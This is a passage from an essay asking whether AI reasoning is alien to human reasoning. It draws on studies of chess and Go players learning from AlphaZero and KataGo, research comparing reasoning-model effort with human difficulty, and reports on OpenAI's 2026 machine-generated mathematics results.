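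One puzzle shows the kind of idea they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king, which in one continuation made it worthwhile for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they hadn't combined the two in this way. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

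The evidence is encouraging but thin. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results this mixed would ordinarily give a standard error of at least 0.3. No comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without the lesson. The researchers acknowledge that the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a grandmaster apparently didn't learn one concept that involved advancing pawns to gain space instead of winning back material.

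The researchers kept only concepts that were easy to teach to another program, so the study doesn't show what proportion of AlphaZero's knowledge a person could learn. It does show that a machine can have useful ideas that the best players in the world lack, and that those players can partly learn them from a few examples.

### Go players after 2016

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A mind with enough breadth might find such a move using only ideas that people can also have.

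Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare each of 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 with the best one available. The quality of human moves had barely changed in 66 years, then rose sharply once players could study with such programs. Players also began to play new moves earlier in the game, departing from known sequences. Before 2016, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the group's quality index, compared with only 0.09 points lower afterwards.

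The players seem to have learned something general about how to judge a position, rather than just memorising the machine's moves. Their play improved even in the 60 per cent of cases where they chose something other than KataGo's favourite move. It also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before, and immediately after an opponent had made a move that the program wouldn't have made.

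The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. But *Computers and chess masters* reports that Korean players who had no access to the new programs during military service didn't improve significantly, while their peers did. The paper also cites research in which the improvement levelled off after less than two years, at about two percentage points per move.

People have learned some of the machines' methods but remain far behind. No human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. By the usual formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it. The studies don't show how much of this gap comes from searching more positions and how much from ideas that players haven't yet absorbed. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017,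 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. The version that beat him wasn't very close to perfect play either, since within months it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

A machine could also seem alien because of what it gets wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it resembles ours and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. It can be familiar outwardly, if it succeeds and fails where we do, or inwardly, if it works the way we do. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate, as we do. AI has neither our ancestry nor our needs, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel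 expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

Like Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence, because the ranking would depend on how much weight someone gave to each task. Ordinary people do badly in most possible environments, and can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is arbitrary to count only the tasks that suit us.

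Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to *adversarial examples*, pictures altered so slightly that people can't see the change, but that cause an image-recognition program to give an absurd answer. They cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody concludes that people aren't intelligent. By the same reasoning, Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad ability from a high score on an IQ test.

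They are right that we can infer little about a mind's other abilities from one absurd mistake. Their prediction that AI will keep its odd gaps is less certain. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that mathematics used to be strangely hard for language models. It has since become one of their strengths. New gaps may appear as old ones close, but a particular weakness needn't be permanent.

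An odd mixture of abilities is also weak evidence of odd reasoning. An extremely fast mind that can relate only two factors at a time would look very strange from outside, even if we could take every step of its thinking ourselves.

### Too fast to follow

In his essay about a virtual world that speeds up, Marcus Hutter argued that outsiders might not recognise a fast mind as a mind. The world's inhabitants would use their computers more and more efficiently, until their activity looked like random noise from outside.

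A pattern, in this argument, is anything that lets us describe a message more briefly. For example, a million digits that go 010101 and so on can be described as "01, half a million times". A fully compressed message has no such pattern left, because we could use it to shorten the message again. Random digits rarely have one either. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* zeros and ones, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by that much. Someone who doesn't know how to unpack a fully compressed message therefore can't tell it from a series of coin tosses.

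But this argument is about how a mind stores and sends information. A compressed copy of *Pride and Prejudice* also looks like noise, and decompressing it gives a novel about marriage. If outsiders knew how to decode the mind's activity and slow it down, they might find ordinary thoughts about ordinary concerns.

Depth and speed can make a piece of reasoning too long for a person to follow, even when every step is familiar. At the pace of normal thought, a person would need 27 years to follow one day's thinking by a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. If the thinking had a short summary, she could read that and check the parts that worried her. If it didn't, as with the longest forced wins in chess, she could confirm any single step but never understand the whole.

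### Whether machines find the same problems hard

If language models reasoned in a completely alien way, we might expect them to struggle with different problems from people. Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven types of reasoning task. They counted the tokens that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, produced for each problem, and compared them with the time that people took. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the model wrote more on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.57 within a task and a correlation of 0.97 across the seven tasks. According to MIT News, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and the model, and the ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from grids of coloured squares, took the most.

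The figure of 0.97 comes from only seven points. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation between problems, so people and the model also differed a good deal. Some of the agreement might come only from the length of the questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that longer questions took people longer, with a correlation of 0.67, and removed this effect before comparing people with models. The correlation for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B remained highly significant.

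Hu and Wang describe three published objections. Vankov and colleagues noted that models write at length even about 2 + 2, and that telling GPT-OSS-120B to try harder hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks. Hu had argued separately that what a model writes may not reflect the computation that produces its answer. Dujmović compared people and models to birds and cars, which may take more or less time over the same journeys without moving in the same way. De Varda's group replied that they were claiming a similarity in how effort matches difficulty, not in the underlying mechanism.

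Hu and Wang then tested two GPT-OSS models on six of the tasks. The models wrote more when arithmetic was harder, with more numbers, more digits or a digit to carry, in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit slowed people significantly when the problem was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed the same difference. That is hard to explain if models write more about anything that looks long. Hu and Wang also changed a setting meant to control the models' effort, but it barely affected how much the models wrote about arithmetic, so this part of the experiment shows little.

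A simple explanation for all this is that the harder problems require more steps. Adding three numbers takes more work than adding two, whether a person or a computer does it. The results are therefore evidence that, at least on these tasks, what is hard for us isn't easy for the model, but they can't show whether it takes the same steps as we do. They also depend on training. In work that Hu and Wang cite, smaller models learned to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. Their reasoning kept the same form, but its average correlation with human effort fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

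### Hundreds of new proofs

Those tasks take people seconds or minutes. Research mathematics is a better place to look for alien reasoning, and the amount of machine-made mathematics available to judge grew sharply in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February challenge called First Proof, which gave AI systems a week to solve ten research-level questions. The results were mixed. One mathematician found the methods in the correct solutions old-fashioned rather than alien. He told Scientific American that the solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", while his own field was trying to build the mathematics of the 21st.

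In May, an internal model at OpenAI answered a question that Paul Erdős had asked in 1946, about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected the number to grow barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1.014. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that independent mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told The Washington Post (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026) that such work exhausts people because they have to keep so many things in mind and make them all fit, and that AI has an advantage there. This sounds like a claim about the number of variables a reasoner can handle at once, but Bubeck works for the company, and checking many conditions one after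 another would look much the same from outside.

OpenAI published ten more results in August. The manuscripts totaled 249 pages, or about 25 per result, which is a normal length for a research paper. People helped the model write them, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Peer review hadn't begun when noze described the results. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

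The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, but nearly all of the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports.

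Few people have had time to check the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI accepts that proofs without one may contain errors. One day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Engadget described the results as confirmed by the company's mathematical advisory group, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group hasn't endorsed them.

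A proof that passes in Lean follows rules of logic that people chose, so these results don't support the idea of a machine with its own logic. But Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or its method original. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, it had instead found published solutions that the mathematician who lists the problems didn't know about.

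The first reactions to the October manuscripts mostly concerned how many there were and what they meant for the profession, rather than whether the methods were new. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* collects several. Scott Aaronson compared mathematicians to someone who spends a lifetime learning to survive in a rainforest, then finds a resort with heated pools next door. Timothy Gowers had said earlier that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within the year. Terence Tao shared a statement from a group of mathematicians who called the release a show of power rather than scholarship and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI.

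Some mathematicians worry more about understanding than about correctness. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs were always by-products of mathematics, and that its real product is human understanding. Tao told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that people must also check, explain and understand proofs, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. If mathematicians can do that for the October proofs, the methods will be unfamiliar at most, and people can learn them, as the grandmasters partly learned AlphaZero's.

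A finished proof shows little of the search that led to it. A mathematician may fill a notebook with false starts and then publish six pages, and a model may do the same on a much larger scale. OpenAI released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. For the rest, mathematicians can judge whether an argument looks familiar, but they can't see whether the model reached it in a way a person might have.
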